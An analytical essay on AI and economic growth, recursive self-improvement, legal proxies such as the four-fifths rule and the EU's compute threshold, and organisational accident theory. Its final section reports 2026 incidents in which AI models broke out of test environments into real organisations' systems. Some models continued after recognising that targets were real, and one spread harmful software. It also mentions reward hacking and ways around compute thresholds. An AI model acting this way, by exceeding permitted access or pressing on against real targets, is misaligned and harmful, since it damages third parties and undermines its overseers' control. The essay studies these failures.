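Economists and AI specialists hardly differ in their forecasts for the next few years. They differ much more on growth around 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. The economists' median forecast of 3.5% a year would double the economy in about 20 years, and the specialists' median of 5.3% would double it in 13 or 14. In this scenario, the specialists expect faster growth than the economists but a lower income for the typical household. The forecasts still overlap, because the typical economist's 80% range of 1% to 7% includes the specialists' median.

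The AI specialists and the economists expected similar progress in AI. The specialists gave moderate or rapid progress a 62% chance, and the economists gave it 61%. The survey also described the rapid scenario to everyone, so the economists' lower forecasts for that scenario cannot come from overlooking what AI might do.

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 finished the survey, which took about eight hours. Nearly half of the AI specialists worked in policy, so their median forecasts do not show what engineers think. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, refers to "69 leading economists", but only two came from the group the survey team had chosen for their fame, and 37% had published in one of the discipline's top five journals. Respondents also saw historical data beside each question, which may have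 pulled all the forecasts towards past values.

### Where the models part

Economists disagree about AI and growth mostly because they disagree about how much human work AI can replace. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI can help with half of them. If AI does its half ten times faster, the project takes 55 hours. If it does its half a hundred times faster, the project still takes 50.5 hours, and no improvement could bring the total below 50. Economists call the remaining human work a bottleneck. An analyst who extrapolated from the AI's speed would expect enormous progress, but the firm's output would not even double.

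If AI could also do the other half, the limit would disappear. Firms could then replace labour with capital in every task, and output could grow as fast as they could build computers and robots. If the machines also did the research that improves them, growth might keep accelerating. Karger and colleagues describe models at both extremes. Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to take over few valuable tasks soon, estimates that it will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly substitute for human labour.

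Growth also depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy. In the survey, economists most often explained their modest forecasts by saying that diffusion is slow and uneven. Electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably, because firms had to reorganise around them. Computer scientists' benchmarks track what AI can do, but extending their trend doesn't show how soon a hospital or a builder will use it. Economists also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

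Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about AI rather than economics. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variation in economists' forecasts of growth to 2030. Disagreement about what would happen within a given scenario accounted for 16.1% of the total, compared with only 0.3% for disagreement about which scenario was likely. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty.

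This does not quite settle the argument. The probability of rapid progress looks unimportant in this survey largely because most of its economists think the consequences would be modest. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But the median economist thinks rapid progress would raise growth by only about one percentage point, so moving from 6.7% to 20% would change her overall growth forecast by roughly 0.1 points. The same change in probability would move the forecast of somebody who expected 30% growth after rapid progress by more than 3.5 points. Respondents may also have imagined different machines when they read the same scenario, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge, and some disagreement about AI would then look like disagreement about economics.

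### Can AI speed up its own development?

Safety researchers are particularly interested in one part of the growth question, which is whether AI systems will speed up AI research. If they do, their successors may speed it up further, leaving less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that an AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) asks whether this feedback is strong enough to make progress accelerate even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power do not grow.

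They draw the process as a set of arrows and attach to each an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find better algorithms. Multiplying the elasticities around this loop shows whether each round is stronger than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many benchmarks, by about 4.5 points. But the next improvements are harder to find. In the past, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which suggests that once efficiency doubles, keeping up the same pace takes twice the effort. For progress to keep that pace without more effort, the 4.5-point gain must double research productivity, or raise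 it by about 15% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point actually raises research productivity by about 9%. Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive, and Anthropic's models gained 16 points over the same period, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, the 4.5 points would raise research productivity by just under 50%, but the loop needs a 100% increase. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

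The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of ten times. If the higher estimate is right and nothing else changes, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the 9% figure would exceed it. But they also think the engineers probably exaggerated Claude's effect. If Claude actually doubled their productivity, the figure would be about 4%, below both thresholds. In a note for METR (2026), two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

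An acceleration could also end if researchers lack the computing power to test all the ideas that AI produces, or if the easy improvements come first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest. Many observers currently think such agents pick only the low-hanging fruit. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

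Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which raise output elsewhere. AI might improve very quickly at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, and much more slowly at messier work. This is close to the teacher's problem, since developers can most easily reward what they can verify. AI specialists could then be right about rapid progress in their own field while economists are right about modest growth in the rest of the economy.

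In their note, the two METR members say that they wrote the paper with "7 other economists", so it might not appear in a count of papers with co-authors from different disciplines. It still depends on machine learning research for its measures of capability and algorithmic progress, and the two economists at METR work alongside people who test AI models.

Cunningham and colleagues lacked data for their calculation. They found no public figures for one of its main inputs, how much AI companies spend on running their own models for research. An economist employed by one of the companies might be able to look the number up. The paper therefore lists measurements that companies could publish without revealing much. The ideal study would give research teams random amounts of staff and computing power, which would be expensive. A much cheaper study would ask research managers how much faster they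 would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

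## Law: what happens when a legal rule becomes a number

Judges fill gaps in statutes much as they fill gaps in contracts, by working out what a general phrase means in the case before them. This is slow, and ordinary software cannot apply a phrase like "substantially different", so regulators and programmers often prefer a number. US agencies use a ratio of 0.8 to spot possible discrimination in hiring, and some computer scientists have mistaken that ratio for the law itself. The European Union uses a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to identify AI models that may pose severe risks, and critics in machine learning think it is a poor guide to risk.

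### The four-fifths rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination on grounds of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer could break this law without intending to. The company had required a high-school education or a pass in an intelligence test. Both requirements shut out a disproportionate number of Black applicants, and neither had much to do with how well people did the job. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991.

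A disparate impact case can have three stages. The person suing must show that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective practice with less impact.

Agencies with limited staff need a quicker way to decide which employers to look at. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and several other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include the four-fifths rule. To apply it, an official divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most successful group. In the EEOC (2024) edition of the guidelines, a result below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence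 of "adverse impact", the guidelines' term for disparate impact. The agencies worked through an example in the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*:

| Group | Selection rate | Rate divided by 60% | Below 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 1.00 | No |
| Black | 51% | 0.85 | No |
| Hispanic | 48% | 0.80 | No |
| American Indian | 45% | 0.75 | Yes |

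The agencies added that the rule is "not intended as a legal definition" and keeps their attention on serious discrepancies. It can mislead in either direction. Suppose a ban on applicants with an arrest record excludes 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The selection rates are then 90% and 96%, which gives a ratio of 0.94 and passes easily. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the figures come from a very large sample and the ban excludes Hispanic people two and a half times as often. Conversely, an employer who hires 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women has a ratio of 0.67, but the agencies would not act on four hires alone. If one of those jobs had gone to a woman instead of a man, women would have had the higher rate.

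Courts usually put more weight on tests of statistical significance, which estimate how easily chance could produce a difference. If an employer selects 45% of one group and 60% of another, the ratio is 0.75 however many people applied. With 20 applicants in each group, a simple test gives p = 0.34, so chance is a plausible explanation. With 200 in each, p falls to about 0.003. The agencies preferred the ratio because a significance test can easily miss a large, real difference when an employer hires few people.

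The EEOC repeated these warnings for hiring software in *Select Issues* (2023), which called the ratio "merely a rule of thumb" and suggested that employers ask vendors whether they had relied on it or on statistical significance. Employers have good reason to ask, because they may be liable for a discriminatory tool that someone else built.

### From rule of thumb to definition

By then computer scientists had also adopted the ratio. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) traces this to a 2015 paper by Michael Feldman and colleagues, which defined "disparate impact" mathematically. Under this definition, a set of decisions has disparate impact if the minority's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the majority's is 0.8 or less.

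Watkins and colleagues list the changes in wording that turn the guidelines into this formula. The formula leaves out the federal agencies and defines disparate impact by what they treated as evidence of it. It also replaces hiring with any decision that has a favourable outcome, reduces several racial and ethnic groups to two, and labels the group with the highest rate the majority.

Some of these changes alter the answer. If an employer selects 45% of the majority and 60% of the minority, the guidelines give 0.75 and flag possible discrimination against the majority. The formula gives 60/45, or 1.33, and flags nothing. The threshold has also moved slightly, so a ratio of exactly 0.80, like that of the Hispanic applicants in the agencies' example, passes under the guidelines but fails under the formula. The user must also decide which outcome is favourable, since the arrest-record example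 gives 0.94 if selections are counted and 2.5 if rejections are. That choice is easy for a job offer but harder when bail is granted to somebody who cannot pay it.

The formula leaves out most of the legal test, including the employer's defence and the search for a less harmful alternative. The programmer also draws the comparison group from whatever data is available, although the choice of group can decide a case. A test of whether a Brooklyn fire service disadvantages women, for example, could compare its staff with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. According to Watkins and colleagues, some claims have failed because the group chosen was too broad.

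They call the mistake epistemic trespassing, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's term for when people competent in one field pass judgement in another where they lack competence. Borrowing a formula from law becomes trespassing when somebody gives the formula a legal name and draws legal conclusions from it.

The mistake spread through software toolkits that programmers can download to test a model for bias. Watkins and colleagues found the 0.8 threshold in most of the toolkits they examined. Aequitas passes a model if the ratio lies between 0.8 and 1.25, and applies the same limits to other measures, such as the rate of false alarms. IBM's AI Fairness 360 uses the threshold in a tutorial on medical spending, which has nothing to do with employment. Audit-AI's documentation describes a ratio above 0.8 as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC".

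Watkins and colleagues put total downloads at more than 600,000, but this overstates how widely the error had spread. About 392,000 of the downloads were of Microsoft's Fairlearn, which suggested no threshold and did not call its ratio disparate impact. The other three toolkits with published figures had about 284,000 between them, and downloading a toolkit does not show that anyone used it to make a legal claim. The paper documents misleading labels thoroughly, but it gives no case in which an employer relied on one and lost in court. It also goes too far in calling the metric irrelevant to a legal finding, because the ratio can start an investigation that leads to one. The paper deliberately does not cover how regulators use the ratio.

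The explanation offered for the mistake resembles trained incapacity. Computer scientists learn to remove details from a problem so that they can reuse the solution, and lawyers may regard those details as the substance of the problem. But Fairlearn's developers worked in the same field and avoided the error. Watkins and colleagues also found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, found none, and took 0.8 from IBM's toolkit. He may never have learned to see the legal difficulty, or he may just have needed a number quickly.

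### What remains of the rule in 2026

The US government has since turned against the guidelines that contain the rule. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact lower priority in civil rights enforcement. That September the EEOC told its offices to close complaints based only on disparate impact, according to The Independent's *Civil rights agency drops a key tool used to investigate workplace discrimination*.

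In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, made the legal argument in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal results without regard to the employer's likely intent. It argued that such liability pushes employers to make decisions by race. Its main example was New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam after white candidates did better than others. The office said disparate impact should count only where it points to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The Justice Department told employers that they need only show that a practice is reasonable or useful, or that it helps to serve a valid business purpose.

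This could make some of the toolkits' remedies risky. Several include a "disparate impact remover", which alters the data until the ratio passes. The Office of Legal Counsel regards even a neutral-looking change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. If a court agreed, an employer might violate discrimination law by using the remover, even if they were trying to comply.

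The opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court decision, according to the National Law Review's *The Death of Disparate Impact?* (2026). On 16 October 2026 the EEOC sent the White House's regulatory office a final rule withdrawing the interpretive parts of its guidelines, which probably include the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that the agency expected to finish in November, with the rule taking effect in January 2027. Until then the guidelines remain in place for private employers.

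Withdrawing them would not repeal Title VII. Workers could still sue, and states such as Illinois and New Jersey have their own rules on discriminatory hiring software. A developer who thought that the ratio was the law might conclude that the law had been repealed. Developers are also likely to keep applying the ratio after it is withdrawn, since a threshold copied into a toolkit stays there until somebody removes it.

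### The European Union's 10²⁵ operations

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", broadly those whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm. These providers must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps on decimal numbers.

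A common way to estimate the number of operations used to train a model is to multiply 6 by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). For each token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations, for a total of six. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those are counted.

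A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. With 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the total is about 3.8 × 10²⁵, well above it. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) gives a similar figure, about 4 × 10²⁵, for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The smaller model would cross the threshold if it were trained on about 24 trillion tokens, whether or not the extra text made it more dangerous.

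Compute thresholds appeal to lawmakers because a developer can do this multiplication before training starts. Nobody can test a model's capabilities until it exists, and experts then disagree about what the tests show. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which favours such thresholds, calls them an indirect but pragmatic proxy that lets regulators intervene early. A US executive order, since revoked, briefly set a similar threshold at 10²⁶ operations, above which developers had to report to the government.

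### Why the line may miss dangerous models

Training computation is an indirect measure of risk. More computation tends to make a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm, but neither link is reliable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore calls training computation "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" and argues that it should never be used to decide whether a risky activity goes ahead. Other critics object that thresholds such as 10²⁵ floating-point operations are arbitrary and lack a scientific basis.

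Better algorithms weaken the first link every year. If they become three times as efficient annually, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed in their work on AI research, a developer could match the capabilities of the 405-billion-parameter model after two years with about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the threshold.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a large one, has a similar effect. Suppose the large model writes a trillion tokens of training text for the small one. Under a recital to the Act, the computation used to produce this text counts, but at about two operations per parameter per token it comes to only 8 × 10²³ operations. The 70-billion-parameter model would stay below the threshold unless regulators also counted the training of its teacher. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation among the ways around thresholds,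 along with fine-tuning and splitting a training run between places that report separately. It adds that no regime has an independent technical means of checking the totals developers report.

The Act's threshold also excludes computation done after training, when the model is in use, as *Beyond Training* (2026) notes. Many recent models do better on hard problems if they generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A model that writes 100,000 tokens does about a hundred times as much arithmetic as one that writes 1,000, but its training total stays the same. *Beyond Training* concludes that such thresholds work as a preliminary screen but cannot be used to govern a model once it exists.

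### What the Act provides in reply

The Act's drafters anticipated some of this. The threshold creates only a presumption, which a provider can rebut by showing that its model does not pose systemic risk (*Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria such as its benchmark performance and number of users. It can also change the threshold or add benchmarks by a delegated act, which is much quicker than passing a new law.

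These provisions answer the charge that the Act confuses computation with risk, but they do less to resolve the practical difficulty. To designate a small model, the Commission has to notice it and then judge its capabilities, which is the slow and disputed work the number was supposed to reduce. *Beyond Training* also reports an objection by Carey, more to the legal concept than to the figure. Carey argues that by making "systemic risk" the trigger for its strictest duties, the Act leaves private companies to decide much of what the term means.

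Whether regulators should raise or lower the threshold depends on what the law is meant to cover. As companies train larger models, more of them pass 10²⁵, so a regulator who wants to cover only the most advanced should raise it. As algorithms improve, a given dangerous capability needs less computation, so a regulator who wants to cover every model that dangerous should lower it. Engineers can estimate both trends, but choosing between these aims is a question of legal interpretation. The Act's comparison with "the most advanced" models suggests that it is meant to cover the leading models.

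### Law as a guide for AI systems

Some researchers want AI systems to use more of the law than the rules that have been turned into numbers. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) defines legal alignment as research on designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. It treats law as useful both for deciding how a system should behave and for getting it to behave that way.

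For a hiring assistant, a legal rule might be the ban on discrimination by sex. Legal methods would include comparing a new case with decided ones and asking what a rule is for. An assistant that reasoned this way might notice, as the federal agencies noticed, that a ratio of 0.67 based on four hires proves little. This is close to what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted from a robot that encounters a vase its contract does not mention. Law also has a claim to legitimacy that a company's own list of values lacks, because legislatures and courts make law in public and people can challenge it.

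The hiring assistant also shows how hard this would be. In 2026 it would find a 2023 EEOC document on how to detect disparate impact, a Justice Department opinion that rejects the approach behind that document, and state laws that adopt the approach. A human lawyer would tell her client that the law is unsettled and ask how much risk he wants to take. A system ranking 500 applicants must act on one reading, which its developer will have either chosen or left to chance.

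A system that obeyed every law could still do harm, because much harmful conduct is legal, especially where the technology is new. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* presents its methods as a supplement to other approaches, which partly answers this objection. Laws are also designed for people who fear penalties and have intentions that a court can examine. A fine does not deter a program, so it has to deter the company that built or used it.

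To train a model to obey the law, developers have to score how lawful its behaviour is, and that score is another number used in place of a legal judgement. If the people who design the score treat 0.8 as the test for discrimination, the model will learn their mistake.

### Two different mistakes

The Act's drafters called the 10²⁵ threshold a presumption and attached exceptions to it, much as the American agencies did with the four-fifths rule in 1978. The text therefore does not suggest that lawmakers mistook a technical proxy for the risk itself. But programmers later copied the four-fifths ratio without its exceptions, and the same could happen to 10²⁵. A company's checklist might read "below 10²⁵, no systemic risk", and a busy manager would have no reason to doubt it.

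The two numbers also have different legal effects. An employer whose ratio is 0.75 has not necessarily broken any law, but a provider whose model passes 10²⁵ has extra duties unless it rebuts the presumption. An error in the European number therefore has consequences even if everyone reads the Act correctly.

A lawyer could have corrected the toolkits quickly, since the exceptions come immediately after the four-fifths rule in the guidelines. The European lawmakers would have gained less from consulting machine learning researchers, who could tell them that training computation is a poor proxy for risk but had no dependable measure to replace it.

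## Sociology of accidents: organisations as a cause of AI failures

A threshold for training computation applies equally to two companies that use the same amount, even if only one tests its models carefully. Early AI safety research also concentrated on the system and left out the organisation around it. By then, sociologists and safety engineers had spent decades studying how organisations cause accidents. The incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 can help show how much of that work applies to AI.

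### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wanted to move the discussion of AI accidents away from superintelligent machines and towards problems that researchers could already study by experiment. They defined an accident as a case in which a designer had a task in mind but the system produced harmful and unexpected results. They sorted five problems by where the design process went wrong, and illustrated each with a robot that cleans an office:

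| Problem | What goes wrong | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective is wrong | Knock over a vase because it can then clean faster |
| Reward hacking | The objective is wrong | Cover a mess so that it no longer sees it |
| Scalable oversight | The objective is right but too expensive to check often | Throw away a stray phone because it can't keep asking whose it is |
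| Safe exploration | The learning process | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out ways to mop |
| Distributional shift | The learning process | Use methods it learned in an office on a factory floor |

The cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has a designer but no manager or installation contractor. Amodei and colleagues left such people out on purpose. They wrote that they strongly supported work on fairness, economics and policy, but that their paper was about a different class of problem. Since they announced the omission, it is hard to attribute to trained incapacity or disregard.

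Counting only technical causes does more damage in a system for classifying real accidents. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) proposes labels based partly on the AI safety community's expertise, and its failure causes are all "of a technical nature". Anyone who used only those labels could not record that a supervisor ignored a warning.

### The test driver and the stop button

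In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) looked for real cases of three of the five problems. For safe exploration, they chose two car crashes. In one, in March 2018, an experimental Uber car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had not identified a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and the test driver, who was there to take over, was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found that Uber's managers could review how their drivers behaved but "rarely did so", and criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture". Raji and Dobbe call this the official cause, although in the title of the press release they cite, the board wrote only that it "contributed".

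The other crash killed the driver of a Tesla in May 2016. The car's Autopilot did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky, so it did not brake. The driver could have overridden it at any time, which is the kind of control that AI safety researchers try to preserve when they study interruptibility. But he was relying on the car, so even a perfect override would not have helped him. The investigators named overreliance on automation among the main causes.

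Both crashes had a technical and a human cause, and removing either might have prevented them. If Uber's software had recognised the pedestrian, the driver's phone would not have mattered. Raji and Dobbe therefore overstate their case when they conclude that investigators hardly ever attribute such failures to a technological malfunction. The handful of cases they picked to make their argument can't show how often organisations are to blame.

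Raji and Dobbe's other examples are less like accidents. Netflix released customer data for a competition to improve its recommendations, and some customers sued over their privacy. Raji and Dobbe use this to question the assumption made in 2016 that a designer would regret a harmful side effect, since a company may know about the harm and profit from it anyway. They also discuss a cancer hospital in Houston that spent $62 million on an IBM tool for recommending treatments. Privacy law kept patient records out of the system, so the tool learned from guidelines and journal articles. It could not adapt when results from very few patients changed the treatment of lung cancer. The project ended before any physician trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

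Raji and Dobbe relied on accident reports and on research into how people use automation. They did not cite the sociologists who had spent decades studying why organisations have accidents, perhaps because theirs was a short workshop paper.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The best known of these sociologists is Charles Perrow, who developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. He argued that two properties make a system prone to disaster. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) define both in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling means the parts depend on each other so closely that a change in one quickly affects many others. In a system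 with both properties, small faults combine and spread before anyone works out what is happening.

Perrow thought such accidents were inevitable, and concluded that people should not build these systems if an accident would be extremely serious. He did not expect extra safety devices to help, because they add complexity. In 1966, for example, a piece of metal installed in a Michigan reactor as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

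A rival group of researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organisations and credited their success to habits such as constantly watching for possible failures and deferring to the people who know the work best. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Like Merton, they were wary of bureaucratic rules, which they thought could stop experts from using what they know.

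*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticises both schools. Perrow rated nuclear weapons among the most complex and tightly coupled systems, but none had ever detonated by accident. He rated mining much lower, although it has historically been very dangerous. He admitted that he might have inferred how tightly coupled an industry was from how often it had accidents, which would make his theory circular.

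The high-reliability researchers chose organisations for their good records, so they could not tell whether the habits they observed had produced those records. The organisations also had unusual advantages. Their technology changed slowly, they understood it almost completely, and safety was often the main purpose of the job. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers kept it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and plenty of space between aircraft.

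Leveson and colleagues also accuse both schools of confusing safety with reliability. A reliable part meets its specification, but a system made of reliable parts can still be dangerous. When the Mars Polar Lander extended its legs during descent, they produced a burst of false signals, as expected. The software was designed to treat such signals as evidence of landing, so it shut down the engines too early and the craft crashed, although no part had failed.

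On this view, nobody can call a valve safe on its own, because safety depends on how the valve, the rest of the plant, its operators and its managers affect each other. Leveson and colleagues treat an accident as a failure of control. Every controller, whether a manager or a computer, acts on a model of the process it controls, and accidents often happen when that model is wrong. Controllers need feedback to correct their models, so a missing report can be as dangerous as a broken part. In an analysis of NASA's plans to return people to the Moon, they found that trying to speed up development would shorten the schedule by less than 2% and make the design much less safe.

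Leveson and colleagues' criticism of the sociologists is more convincing than their evidence for the method they propose instead. They list organisations to which they have applied the method, but they do not compare accident rates with and without it.

Some AI researchers knew this literature early, and their papers made its ideas available to anyone in AI safety who looked for them. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) argued that in high-risk uses, an AI system and the people around it must together work as a high-reliability organisation. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) discusses both schools at some length, and *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) combines them in a practical guide.

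### Thirty practitioners and two methods

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, asked whether people in AI companies could use methods from safety engineering. In summer 2022 they interviewed 30 people, from six companies, whose jobs involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. They asked about current practice and then introduced two safety engineering methods.

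The first, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), breaks a product into parts or steps and asks how each could fail. The team scores every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores. Suppose a company's testers worry that a test machine may have an unnoticed internet connection, and give it 8, 2 and 9. The product is 144. Software that often crashes during a test might get 2, 9 and 1, or 18, so the team would check the connection first. (Rismani and colleagues describe the third scale as running from least to most likely to be detected, which would give priority to the failures that are easiest to notice. Engineers normally score it the other way round.)

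The second method, System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), comes from Leveson's work. The team starts with the losses people want to avoid, then maps who controls what and what feedback they receive. For each action, the team asks what would happen if somebody failed to take it, did the wrong thing instead or acted at the wrong time. In the same example, the team might ask what would happen if two companies each assumed the other had disconnected the machine. One product manager observed that sociologists think in terms of harm and engineers in terms of failure, which is roughly how the two methods differ.

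The interviewees thought both methods would bring useful structure to work that was often improvised, but they were less hopeful that their companies would adopt them. One manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would need to hire a new type of person. Product teams gain from launching products and research teams from publishing papers, so both see a risk assessment as a delay. In some companies the ethics review was optional, and the people who found a problem could not always make anyone fix it.

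Of the four explanations for gaps between fields, incentives and lack of time fit these accounts best. Training also had some effect. Engineers tended to propose changes to the model or its data, while ethicists and social scientists preferred policies, education and changes to the product's design. But one computer scientist who admitted to preferring algorithms added that some problems need policy or the participation of the people affected, so this person did not have a trained incapacity, at least on that point.

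The interviews are weak evidence about the methods themselves. None of the participants was an expert in safety engineering, and they had about five minutes of introduction to each method and ten minutes to discuss it. Only two of the 30 were engineers, although engineers would have to do much of the work. Martelaro and colleagues interviewed eight people for an earlier study and concluded that existing tools could not readily support machine learning. Several participants in the larger study also doubted that either method would work for a language model, which has no single use and whose functions are hard to separate.

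Other researchers have since tried STPA on AI. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) turned it into a set of guidelines for AI systems. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to a published argument for the safety of an AI system and found causes of harm that a less structured analysis might miss. He also found that the leading AI companies did not describe in detail any structured method for finding hazards. These results are promising, but they do not show that a company using STPA would have fewer accidents.

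*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors examine whether an AI company has a culture of actively looking for hidden weaknesses, as well as written safety policies. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), audits of organisational safety are still uncommon. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns against treating safety culture as something a company can install. A good culture makes it acceptable for a junior employee to refuse to proceed, but the employee still has to notice the danger.

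### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. The models were asked to find a secret hidden in a fictional company's network. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) gives the same account but attributes it to Anthropic, so it is not independent confirmation.

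The incidents look like one failure from a distance, but several different things went wrong:

| Part of the incident | What happened | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | The two companies misunderstood each other about internet access | A clear agreement on who checks it |
| Configuration | Test machines could reach the internet | Testing every connection before the first run |
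| Monitoring | Incidents dating back to April went unnoticed until July | Watching the logs during each run |
| Instructions | The prompt set no limits on where to look for the secret | A list of permitted targets |
| Model | Some models continued after seeing signs that a target was real | Further training |

Most of the rows concern organisations. Leveson's approach also explains why the errors did not cancel out. Anthropic, Irregular and the models all worked from the same false assumption about the test environment, so none of them could correct the others. Like the Mars lander's software, the models acted on an assumption that their designers had given them.

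The last row still matters. The oldest of the three models, Opus 4.7, recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real but continued. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then reasoned that it was not. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. It calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". That diagnosis is plausible, but it is also the more convenient one for a company that sells models, since it can fix a test environment much sooner than a model's judgement. Anthropic was arranging for METR to review the incidents independently.

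It is doubtful that these were normal accidents in Perrow's sense. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* notes that Perrow excluded the Challenger explosion and Chernobyl from his theory because he blamed them on serious failures of management. An unchecked connection can also be explained without a theory of complexity. One of the three incidents fits his theory better. Harmful software that Mythos 5 had put online ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new software to check whether it is dangerous, and the model used what it obtained there to get further into the company's systems. The harm came from a combination of parts that each did more or less what they were supposed to do.

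The number of runs also shows a weakness in the idea of a high-reliability organisation. Roberts suggested that an organisation qualifies if it could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times and did not. If every test run counts as an opportunity for catastrophe, Anthropic would easily qualify with its 141,006 runs, even though nobody was watching them properly.

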